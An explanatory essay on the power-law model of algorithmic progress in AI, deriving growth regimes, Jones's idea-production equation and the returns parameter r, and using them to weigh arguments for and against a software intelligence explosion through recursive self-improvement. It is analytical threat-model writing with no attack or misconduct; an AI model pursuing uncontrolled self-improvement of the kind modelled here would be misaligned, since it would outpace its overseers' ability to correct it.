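# Diminishing returns to algorithmic progress: the power-law model and what measured efficiency gains say about its exponent

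## Algorithmic progress, and what diminishing returns to it would mean

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods developers use to build AI systems, as distinct from growth in the hardware they use. A newer method reaches the same performance as an older one with less computation. Researchers have estimated large reductions in computation for image recognition, game playing and language models. Whether this progress can continue at the same pace depends on how much harder each improvement makes the next one to find. Economists describe this with a model from economic growth theory, in which the rate of improvement varies with a power of the level already reached. That exponent matters a good deal to the debate over whether AI could accelerate its own development.

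A modern AI system is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce it. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Researchers measure the computation used for both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a convenient approximation throughout, that training a language model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens thus needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

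Training loss is the usual measure of how well training is going. For a language model, it is the average, over the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08, on that token. Raising the probability to one in four lowers the loss to about 1.39. A benchmark is a cruder but more practical measure, a fixed set of test problems on which different models receive comparable scores.

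Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a formula for this regularity is a scaling law. The one that Ho and colleagues take as their starting point has the form

L = E + a/N^x + b/D^y

where L is the loss, E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, and a, b, x and y are constants fitted to data. If x were 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters would have a middle term half as large. The next tenfold increase would halve it again, which is a smaller cut in absolute terms. So computation has diminishing returns of its own, even when nobody changes the method. That is a separate matter from diminishing returns to research, which concern how fast people can find better methods.

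### Putting a number on a better method

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. For example, if developers need 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain benchmark score, and a new method then reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter as much, then A has risen fourfold.

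The same change has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, the factor by which a developer who kept the old method would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. A compute-equivalent gain measures one particular change, whereas algorithmic efficiency describes the state of the art at a given date. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If algorithmic efficiency, A, was 1 before the new method, a developer who still uses the full 10^22 FLOP now has 4 × 10^22 FLOP of effective compute, and gets the model that the old method would have produced with four times the computation. A developer can therefore use the saving to train a better model instead of training the same model with less computation.

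All this assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is not always true. Ho and colleagues warn that some innovations lose their effect in larger models and that others hardly help in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured compute-equivalent gains may result from growing computation rather than from many new algorithms. The power-law model simplifies this by treating A as a single number, and some of the disputes over the evidence arise from that simplification.

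### Elasticities, exponents and log points

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, with everything else held fixed. If Y is a power function of X, Y = X^a, the elasticity of Y with respect to X equals the exponent a at every value of X. With an exponent of 0.5, a 1% rise in X raises Y by about 0.5%, and a fourfold rise in X doubles Y. With an exponent of 1, Y grows in proportion to X, and with an exponent of 2, a fourfold rise in X multiplies Y by sixteen.

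Growth rates also need a common unit, because the literature states them in several ways, such as the time the necessary computation takes to halve or a multiple per year. Taking the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor puts them all on one scale, measured in log points. A halving every 8.4 months is 12/8.4, or about 1.43, halvings a year. Each halving is worth ln 2, or 0.693, log points, so the rate is 0.99 log points a year.

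| Rate as usually stated | Growth factor of A per year | Log points per year | Doubling time of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed computation halves every 12 months | 2.00 | 0.69 | 12 months |
| Needed computation halves every 8.4 months | 2.69 | 0.99 | 8.4 months |
| Threefold a year | 3.00 | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| Tenfold a year | 10.00 | 2.30 | 3.6 months |

The 8.4-month figure is Ho and colleagues' central estimate for language models. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of threefold a year for pre-training, the main phase of training on bulk text, and tenfold a year as one estimate for the whole process of making a model. Because these gains compound, they are best compared in log points, where tenfold a year is about twice as fast as threefold.

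Log points are also easier to combine, because they add where growth factors multiply. If physical computation grows fourfold in a year (1.39 log points) and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold (1.10), effective compute grows by 2.49 log points, or twelvefold.

Whether returns are diminishing depends on whether growth is measured in absolute or relative terms. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes absolute growth, on which a step from 1 to 2 equals a step from 2 to 3, from relative growth, on which it equals a step from 2 to 4. For example, a research group of constant size with constant tools might raise A by 10% in a year when A is 1, and by 5% in a year when A is 100. Its absolute progress would have risen from 0.1 units a year to 5, but its relative progress would have halved. In the sense that matters for the power-law model, returns to algorithmic research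 diminish when the relative growth rate of A falls as A rises while research effort stays the same.

An observed growth rate that holds steady at 1.10 log points a year does not show that returns are constant, since the number of researchers and the computation available to them may have grown over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Progress in AI could likewise be getting harder, with growing effort so far making up the difference.

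### Good's argument and the assumption in it

The idea that machines might take over this effort is older than modern machine learning. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

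The premises don't justify the word "unquestionably." That a machine can design a better machine doesn't tell us how much better the new one will be. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical reconstruction of the argument, Chalmers (2010) makes the missing premise explicit. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without it, each machine may still be better than the last while the total improvement stays small. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase that yields only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The product of these gains (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ...) never exceeds about 1.21, so even infinitely many generations would bring a total improvement of only about 21%. If every generation gained 10%, twenty-five of them would be enough for a tenfold improvement.

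Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by observing that a relatively small difference in design capacity, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single point on a curve, taken from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The reply seems right, but it does not establish that returns fall off quickly, because an example from the 1930s or 1940s cannot show either way what happens after many rounds of improvement.

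Percentage increases in intelligence also depend on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is less exposed to this problem because it is defined as a ratio of computation, so doubling A halves the FLOP needed for the same result. But A does not measure intelligence, and how much better a system gets at research when A doubles has to be determined separately.

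### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad's main case against an explosion starts by comparing research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. Research in many fields appears to follow this pattern. Thorstad cites work on drug development, where a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. On this view, artificial researchers would also face diminishing returns, because the remaining problems get harder no matter who works on them.

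That claim is about fixed effort. Thorstad says in a footnote that it concerns the rate at which fixed research inputs produce improvements, not the inputs that artificial agents might supply. But whether an explosion is possible also depends on those inputs. If better AI amounts to more or better researchers, the same improvements that use up the easy ideas also increase research effort. So one can accept that ideas become harder to find and still not know whether progress slows down.

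Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which the amount of computing hardware is fixed. At first, one AI system does all the research and writes one paper a month. After two papers, methods have improved enough that the same hardware can run two such systems, each as productive as the first. After the next batch of papers, it can run four. The cases differ only in how many papers each further doubling of efficiency requires. The table compares the results with what would happen if a single system did the work throughout.

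| Papers needed for the first, second and third doubling | Months per doubling with one system throughout | Months per doubling when each doubling also doubles the systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 |

If the same system does the research throughout, every case shows diminishing returns, with each doubling taking longer than the one before. If the gains go back into research, progress slows when the research needed for each doubling triples each time, stays exponential when it doubles, and accelerates when it grows by half. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, so the doubling times add up to only eight months, and efficiency becomes unlimited within that time in the model. Forethought does not expect this to literally happen, since physical limits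 would intervene at some point, but it calls self-sustaining acceleration of this kind on fixed hardware a "software intelligence explosion".

Thorstad argues that even a small rate of diminishing returns becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. This is true, but the number of systems doing the research also compounds. After ten doublings in the accelerating case, the next one requires about 58 times as many papers as the first, while there are 1,024 systems to write them. Diminishing returns therefore don't decide the outcome by themselves; it depends on whether the work required grows faster than the number of systems. Good's argument makes the opposite omission, counting the new researchers but not the growing difficulty of their work.

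To keep things clear, the toy model makes some strong assumptions: all systems are equally good, papers are the only input to progress, and doubling efficiency exactly doubles the number of researchers. It also uses the efficiency of running a system, whereas A, as defined above, concerns the efficiency of training one. Forethought gives a reason to expect a large supply of artificial researchers. Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running a copy of it, so the hardware for one training run could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies. This doesn't establish how much research those copies could do, or how quickly their output would rise with each further gain in A.

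Cunningham and colleagues separate two ways that past algorithmic progress affects the rate of new progress. It has a direct effect by making the remaining ideas harder or easier to find, and the strength of this effect is the exponent on A when research effort is constant. It also has an indirect effect, because higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI contributes more to research. Adding the strengths of the two effects gives a total exponent, which can exceed one even when the constant-effort exponent is well below one.

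## The power-law equation and its three kinds of growth

The simplest model with a total exponent in it is a single equation:

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and p is the total exponent. If research effort is constant, the equation keeps the same form, with the fixed-effort exponent in place of p. Growth economists commonly use a power of A in this way, and Ord (2026) works out the kinds of growth that different powers produce in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

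Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate, k·A^(p−1). It falls as A rises if p is below 1, stays at k if p equals 1, and rises with A if p is above 1. For example, a hundredfold rise in A divides the relative growth rate by 10 at p = 0.5 and multiplies it by 10 at p = 1.5.

### Solving the equation

To find A at a given date, we collect the terms in A on one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from the starting level A0 at time zero. For any p other than 1, the result is

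A = [A0^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

When p is below 1, the bracket grows by the same amount every year and A is a positive power of it, so growth is polynomial. A rises along a straight line at p = 0, with the square of time at p = 0.5 and with the tenth power of time at p = 0.9. At p = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the solution is the exponential A = A0·e^(kt). When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks and A is a negative power of it. The bracket reaches zero at the date

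t* = A0^(1−p) / ((p−1)k)

and A passes every finite level before then. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

The solution also gives the time that A takes to double from any level:

A^(1−p) × (2^(1−p) − 1) / ((1−p)k)

Only the first factor depends on A, and each doubling starts from a level twice as high as the last, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long. The table shows the doubling times for A0 = 1 and k = 1 a year. This gives a starting pace of one log point a year, which is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate for language models.

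| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after t years | (1 + t/2)² | e^t | 1/(1 − t/2)² |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| First three doublings, in years | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 |
| A after one year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| Years until A reaches 1,000 | 61 | 6.9 | 1.94 |
| Years until A reaches 1,000,000 | 1,998 | 13.8 | 1.998 |

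At p = 1.5 the doubling times add up to exactly two years, so A becomes infinite at that point. The three cases are still fairly close together after one year, although their long-run growth is very different.

The doubling rule also gives exponents for Forethought's toy model. In its accelerating case, each doubling took three quarters as long as the one before, so p = 1.42. With a single system doing all the research, each doubling in that case took one and a half times as long, so p = 0.42. The difference is exactly 1 because a research workforce that doubles whenever A doubles multiplies the rate of improvement by A. The exponents also differ by 1 in the slowing case, where p is −0.58 with one system and 0.42 with a growing number of systems.

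For every exponent p below 1, A grows without limit, but ever more slowly relative to its level. Ord includes an exponent of −999 in a table of growth rates, and even there A keeps rising, roughly as the thousandth root of time. Returns diminish more severely in Chalmers's example than under any power law, because gains halve with every generation and the total improvement stays finite. Someone who believes that research will reach a limit therefore needs a different equation, one with an upper bound on A.

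Growth over a decade changes only slightly as p crosses 1. With A0 and k as in the table, A grows in ten years by a factor of about 21,000 at p = 0.999, 22,000 at p = 1 and 23,000 at p = 1.001. At p = 1.001, A does eventually become infinite, but only after a thousand years. How far p is from 1 therefore matters as much as whether it is above or below 1, at least over the next decade.

### What earlier writers assumed about returns

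Versions of this model appeared long before modern language models. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, linked the size of the computer science community, c, in which he counted machines alongside people, to the computing power that a dollar buys, x. Spending at a fixed rate R adds machines to the community, so dc/dt = R·x. The relative growth rate of x is proportional to c. Solomonoff chose the constant of proportionality so that the human community alone (c = 1) would double x every four years, his estimate of the trend at the time.

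In this model, c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive budget. If a year's spending at the initial price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, that date is about 11 years away. It is less than five years away with ten times the budget, and a little over 21 years away with a tenth of the original budget.

This result assumes that a community of constant size doubles x every four years forever. In the terms used here, the fixed-effort exponent is exactly 1, and ideas never get harder to find. Solomonoff knew this was the weak point. Past gains had come from radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" in technologies not yet discovered. In an afterthought he was even more optimistic, suggesting that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times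 the science, because its parts would communicate better than separate people can.

Chalmers quotes a shorter version of the argument, written in 1996 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later marked it obsolete. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the researchers, who are themselves programs running on the computers. After the first doubling they do two years of work in one calendar year, then in six months, then in three months. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so p = 2, and the doubling times add up to four years. Here too, the work needed for a doubling never increases.

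Chalmers himself assumed less about time, because his proportionality thesis doesn't specify how long a generation of systems lasts. In its formal version, if one system exceeds another by some ratio in the relevant ability, then the best system it can design exceeds the other's best by at least the same ratio. The proportional improvement per generation therefore never shrinks. With gains of 10% a generation, ability grows exponentially with the number of generations, and a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. If all generations take equally long, the thesis corresponds to an exponent of at least 1. An actual singularity also requires generations to get shorter, and Chalmers treats that "speed explosion" as logically independent of the explosion in intelligence.

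In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) named the key open issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI improves by investing its improved abilities in itself. He proposed that each side in the debate write down its return-on-investment curve so that people could check it against history. The power-law equation is one such curve, and the value of p is in dispute.

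In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). In the linear version that *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) adapts from him, optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, so intelligence grows exponentially. *Don't Fear the Reaper* also considers the case where recalcitrance grows in proportion to intelligence. The two effects then cancel, and intelligence rises by a nearly constant amount each year, with no explosion. More generally, if optimisation power varies as intelligence to the power a and recalcitrance as intelligence to the power b, the exponent in the power-law equation is p = a − b. The exponential case has p = 1, and the case with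 no explosion has p = 0.

Constant recalcitrance still implies diminishing returns in the relative sense. If optimisation power also stays constant, intelligence rises by the same absolute amount every year, so its relative growth rate falls. The fixed-effort exponent is therefore 0 in Bostrom's linear model and 1 in Solomonoff's. Both models have been used to argue for an explosion, but they make very different assumptions about how hard research is. *Don't Fear the Reaper* also points out that Bostrom gives no units for any of his quantities, and without units nobody can measure a or b.

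### How the exponent depends on the measure

As Thorstad notes, a singularity hypothesis has to specify which quantity is growing. The choice affects the exponent. Suppose that instead of A we track some other measure C that is a power of it, C = A^m, with m positive. By the chain rule, dC/dt = m·A^(m−1)·dA/dt. Substituting k·A^p for dA/dt and rewriting the result in terms of C gives

dC/dt = mk·C^(1 + (p−1)/m)

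The new exponent is 1 + (p−1)/m. Because m is positive, the new exponent is on the same side of 1 as p, and equals 1 when p = 1. But it can be much closer to 1 than p is, or much farther away. With m = 1/2, for example, p = 0.5 becomes 0 and p = 1.5 becomes 2.

In Solomonoff's model, the exponent depends on which quantity we measure. Once the machines far outnumber the people, the size of the community, c, grows roughly as the square root of computing power per dollar, x. The exponent is then 1.5 for x and 2 for c. In Chalmers's more extreme case, each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last and takes half as long to arrive. The exponent is 2 if we measure speed and about 8.3 if we measure intelligence. So an estimate of 2 from one study indicates stronger feedback than an estimate of 1.5 from another only if both use the same measure.

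The problem partly disappears when we consider the whole feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity of AI capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency at about 6.5 when they define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. If they used the square root of that exponential instead, the elasticity would be about 3.25. The elasticity of research effort with respect to capability would then double, so the product of the two, which enters the total exponent, would stay the same.

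Taking the logarithm of A changes the equation more than raising A to a power does. If C = ln A, then dC/dt = k·e^((p−1)C), which is a power law in C only if p = 1. In that case dC/dt is the constant k, so exponential growth in A becomes linear growth in C. Chess ratings are the standard example. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ord observes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so it is equally correct to say that their odds against a fixed opponent have improved roughly exponentially.

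Taking a logarithm can also hide acceleration, since a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not. But it can't remove a singularity, because if A goes to infinity at some date, ln A goes to infinity at the same date. Only a measure with an upper limit can remove one. Ord gives the example of a system whose mean time between failures goes to infinity. If we score the same system by the percentage of answers it gets right, the score reaches 100% on that date.

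### Falling gains on a test with a maximum score

This matters for a popular argument that AI research already shows diminishing returns. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares research spending with scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The yearly gain in score fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. El Louadi takes this as a sign of diminishing returns and as part of a refutation of Good's argument.

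However, MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so yearly gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, no matter how fast the underlying ability improves. For example, suppose a model starts with even odds of answering a question correctly. In the first case in the table, its odds double every year, which is exponential growth. In the second, they grow by a factor of 2, then 2.5, then 3, then 3.5, which is faster than exponential.

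| Year | Score when the odds double yearly | Gain in points | Score when growth in the odds accelerates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 50.0% | |
| 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 13.3 | 83.3% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 88.9% | 8.9 | 93.8% | 10.4 |
| 4 | 94.1% | 5.2 | 98.1% | 4.4 |

Both invented cases end with gains similar to those El Louadi reports, and the accelerating case ends with the smaller gain. The falling MMLU gains are therefore compatible with an exponent below 1, equal to 1 or above 1.

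The spending figures also mix changes in the amount of research with changes in the price of researchers and computation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore subtract price growth before they use spending as a measure of research effort. Progress can speed up even as the effort needed for each further improvement rises, as happens in the accelerating case of Forethought's toy model. El Louadi mistakenly assumes that in an explosion this effort should fall as models take over the work. Rising effort per improvement would be good evidence that the fixed-effort exponent is below 1, if someone measured it on a suitable scale, but it would not settle whether the total exponent is also below 1.

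### When the equation stops applying

An equation with p above 1 can be used without believing that A could become infinite. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down nearby, and he expected only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before the predicted infinity. Ord takes a similar view of the recent models. The curve may be accurate for a short time and still cover a very large range of capability, just as exponential growth can describe a population well until food runs out.

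In the example with p = 1.5, growth becomes implausibly fast near the end of the second year. One day before the year ends, A has reached about 530,000, and the next doubling takes seven hours. One hour before the end, a doubling takes less than 18 minutes. Developers would have to design, train and test better systems within minutes and immediately use them for research. The equation allows this because it has no delay between each small gain in A and its use in making the next one.

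Ord replaces the continuous equation with discrete steps. Each step is one trip around the feedback loop in which AI helps to make better AI, and he calls the time it takes a generation time. If each step adds A² to A, the discrete counterpart of p = 2, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but every value is finite, whereas the continuous equation with the same starting value and k = 1 a year reaches infinity after one year. A singularity in the discrete model requires infinitely many steps in a finite period, so generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because some part of the process will always take a minimum amount of time.

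I find this convincing as an argument against a literal singularity, but growth could still become very fast. Suppose each generation improves A by 10%, and the time per generation falls from six months to one week and then stops falling. Growth rises from 21% a year to about 142-fold a year and stays exponential from then on. There may also be a separate limit on how efficient software can get, which would end the growth altogether.

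The equation assumes that p is the same at every level of A, though feedback doesn't require this. Cunningham and colleagues define the exponent locally, as the slope of the rate of improvement against A on logarithmic axes, and they expect that slope to change. In one of their examples, the total compute for a training process is the sum of the compute used by two parts, and AI can improve only one of them. If both parts use the same amount of compute at the start, even an infinite improvement in that one only doubles overall efficiency. Progress may accelerate for a while, in what they call a "growth spurt", and then stall because of the part that AI can't improve.

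Ord's main counterexample is the equation dA/dt = A·ln A. It might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. Its local exponent is 1 + 1/ln A, which is above 1 whenever A > 1, so growth always accelerates, but A never becomes infinite in finite time. If we square the logarithm, so that dA/dt = A·(ln A)², the local exponent is 1 + 2/ln A, and A does become infinite in finite time.

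Measuring the local exponent would not distinguish these two equations, because the first has an exponent of 1.14 when A is 1,000 and the second has the same exponent when A is a million. Whether growth explodes depends on the total time needed to climb through all levels of A, including those far above any that researchers have observed. Ord therefore regards a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He also recommends tracking whether the exponent is rising or falling, and how far generation times can shrink.

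## Research effort in the equation, and the returns parameter r

The power-law equation hides research effort inside the constant k. That does no harm while effort stays the same, but the effort behind AI research has grown for years, and a model that can learn from this history needs effort as a separate quantity. The economist Charles Jones proposed such an equation in 1995. In the notation used here it is

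dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

where R is research effort and δ is a positive constant that depends on the units. Jones wrote it for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Economists have since applied it to computer hardware, crops and medicine, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. Dividing by A gives the relative growth rate, δ·R^λ·A^(−β). If R never changes, the equation reduces to the earlier one with k = δ·R^λ and the fixed-effort exponent 1 − β.

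The parameter β stands for idea difficulty: the higher it is, the faster relative growth falls as A rises. As in Thorstad's fishing pond, researchers use up the easy ideas first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from language models: removing duplicate text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Developers have already made both gains and can't make them again. But β is a net effect, because researchers also use old discoveries to make new ones. When β is below 1, the same effort produces larger absolute steps as A rises, although they are smaller relative to A. The absolute steps shrink only when β is above 1.

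The other exponent, λ, describes returns to parallel effort. With λ = 0.5, a fourfold increase in the number of researchers only doubles the rate of improvement, because people who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The penalty applies only to simultaneous effort, so ten researchers working for two years achieve more than twenty working for one. If we ignore the rise in difficulty along the way, the ten make twice their first year's progress in two years, while the twenty make 1.41 times that amount in one.

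### Constant effort and growing effort

In an influential earlier model by the economist Paul Romer (1990), β is 0 and λ is 1. The relative growth rate is then δ·R, so a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Solomonoff's forecast rested on the same assumption. Romer considered that research opportunities might diminish, but saw no evidence of this in recent history. But American economic growth has averaged about 2% a year for two centuries despite a large increase in research spending, which under Romer's model should have sped up growth a great deal.

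To see what happens when β is above 0, multiply both sides of Jones's equation by A^(β−1). The left side becomes the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Integrating from the starting level A0 gives

A^β = A0^β + βδ ∫ R^λ dt

This holds for any history of effort. The integral is cumulative research effort, with the exponent λ reducing the contribution of extra researchers at each moment to account for duplicated work.

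If effort is constant, the integral is R^λ·t, and in the long run A grows as t^(1/β). This is the polynomial growth already derived for exponents below 1.

Now let effort grow exponentially at the rate g_R, in log points a year. A can grow at a steady rate g_A only if R^λ·A^(−β) stays constant, which means that λ·g_R = β·g_A. Hence

g_A = λ·g_R/β

Growth also tends towards this rate from any starting point. If A grows faster than this, difficulty rises faster than effort and growth slows; if A grows more slowly, the reverse happens. Progress can therefore be exponential despite diminishing returns, as long as research effort keeps growing exponentially. Once effort stops growing, A eventually grows only as a power of time.

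In this model, a one-off increase in research effort raises the growth rate of A temporarily and the level of A permanently. For example, let λ and β both be 0.5, and let effort and A both grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year. If a laboratory suddenly doubles its effort, which then resumes growing at its old rate, the growth rate of A immediately rises by 41%. After two years it is 12% above its old value, and the difference continues to shrink toward zero. A eventually approaches twice the level it would have had without the increase.

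### The returns parameter

The steady growth rate is g_A = r·g_R, which depends on λ and β only through their ratio, the returns parameter r = λ/β. If effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In Forethought's toy model, where λ is 1, r is 0.63 in the slowing case, 1 in the exponential case and 1.71 in the accelerating case.

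This reading of r assumes that cumulative effort doubles because more people do research. If the same people work for longer instead, they duplicate no extra work, and each doubling of cumulative effort eventually produces 1/β doublings of A. With λ = 0.5, 1/β is twice r.

Erdil and colleagues note that dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of effort gives a rough estimate of r. But r is all that can be estimated from a history of steady exponential growth, because λ = 1 with β = 2 fits it exactly as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 1. Separating the two parameters requires changes in the growth of effort. In the laboratory example, one could estimate λ from the sudden jump in progress and β from how quickly the jump fades.

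### When AI supplies all the effort

Suppose that AI does all the research and that effort rises in proportion to A, so R = c·A for some constant c. Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·c^λ·A^(1−β+λ)

which is the power-law equation again, with total exponent

p = 1 − β + λ = 1 + β(r − 1)

Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold. Much like Forethought's toy model, it treats A as the amount of human-equivalent research that a given amount of computation can run. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for acceleration if progress also needs experiments and the computation needed for them does not fall. The model also assumes full automation.

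The table applies the formula to two published estimates of r. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency progress in AI, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Epoch AI reports 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. Calculating p from r also requires a value for λ, so the table uses λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. It assumes that the first doubling of A takes 8.4 months, the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models.

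| r | λ | β | Fixed-effort exponent | p | Each doubling compared with the last | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 2% shorter | 6.3 |
| 1.07 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 4% shorter | 5.8 |
| 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 7% longer | 9.8 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 15% longer | 14.4 |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take seven years. With λ = 0.5, r = 1.07 shortens that by about eight months. This is mathematically an explosion, but it would take about 31 years, the sum of all the doubling times. With r = 0.83 there is never an explosion, but efficiency still improves a thousandfold in under ten years. The uncertainty in r matters more than the difference between these two central values. With λ = 0.5, Tadepalli's interval translates into values of p from 0.39 to 1.30.

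So r determines which side of the threshold progress is on, but its speed also depends on λ or β. The formula can be rewritten as p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r), which shows that p stays below 1 + λ however large r is, or below 1.5 if λ is 0.5. Strong duplication among AI researchers would therefore rule out the fastest explosions even if ideas hardly got harder to find. It would also make the slowdown milder when r is below 1, as the last two rows show.

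Tadepalli also states the result in terms of A^β, which grows with cumulative research net of duplication. On that scale, r alone determines how the growth rate changes: a 1% rise in A^β changes it by (r − 1)%. With r = 1.07, the growth rate rises by about 5% each time A^β doubles. Converting this to doublings of A again requires β.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence that β is above 0 comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied the American economy as a whole and individual industries, products and firms. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth rate per effective researcher. To count effective researchers, they divide research spending by researchers' wages. If a field's growth rate stays the same while its research effort rises tenfold,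 research productivity has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level.

Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that this doubling now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise over the roughly 43 years of their data is about 0.067 log points a year, while chip density grew by about 0.35. With λ set to 1, as in their calculations, β is 0.067 divided by 0.35, or about 0.2, and r is about 5.

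The estimate of r for the whole economy is much lower. Epoch AI gives a value of about 0.32 from the same paper, which corresponds to a β of about 3.1 if λ is 1. Its own replication produced a median of about 0.25. At r = 0.32, effort has to rise almost ninefold for each doubling of productivity, whereas at r = 5 it has to rise by only about 15% for each doubling of chip density. Research productivity fell in both cases, so ideas can get harder to find whether r is above or below 1.

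An r above 1 for chips doesn't mean that automated chip research would have exploded, because the threshold at r = 1 applies only if research effort rises in proportion to the quantity being measured. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the number of researchers. Like the exponent p, r depends on the measure. If C = A^m, r is m times as large for C as for A. A fair comparison between chips and the economy would require measures that relate to research effort in the same way.

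Some critics question what "harder" means. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, accepts that ideas get harder to find under Bloom and colleagues' specification, but asks "why should that be the benchmark?" The blog Nintil observes that the equation assumes exponential growth, while some technologies improve linearly and others, at least for a time, faster than exponentially. On this view, the paper examines whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

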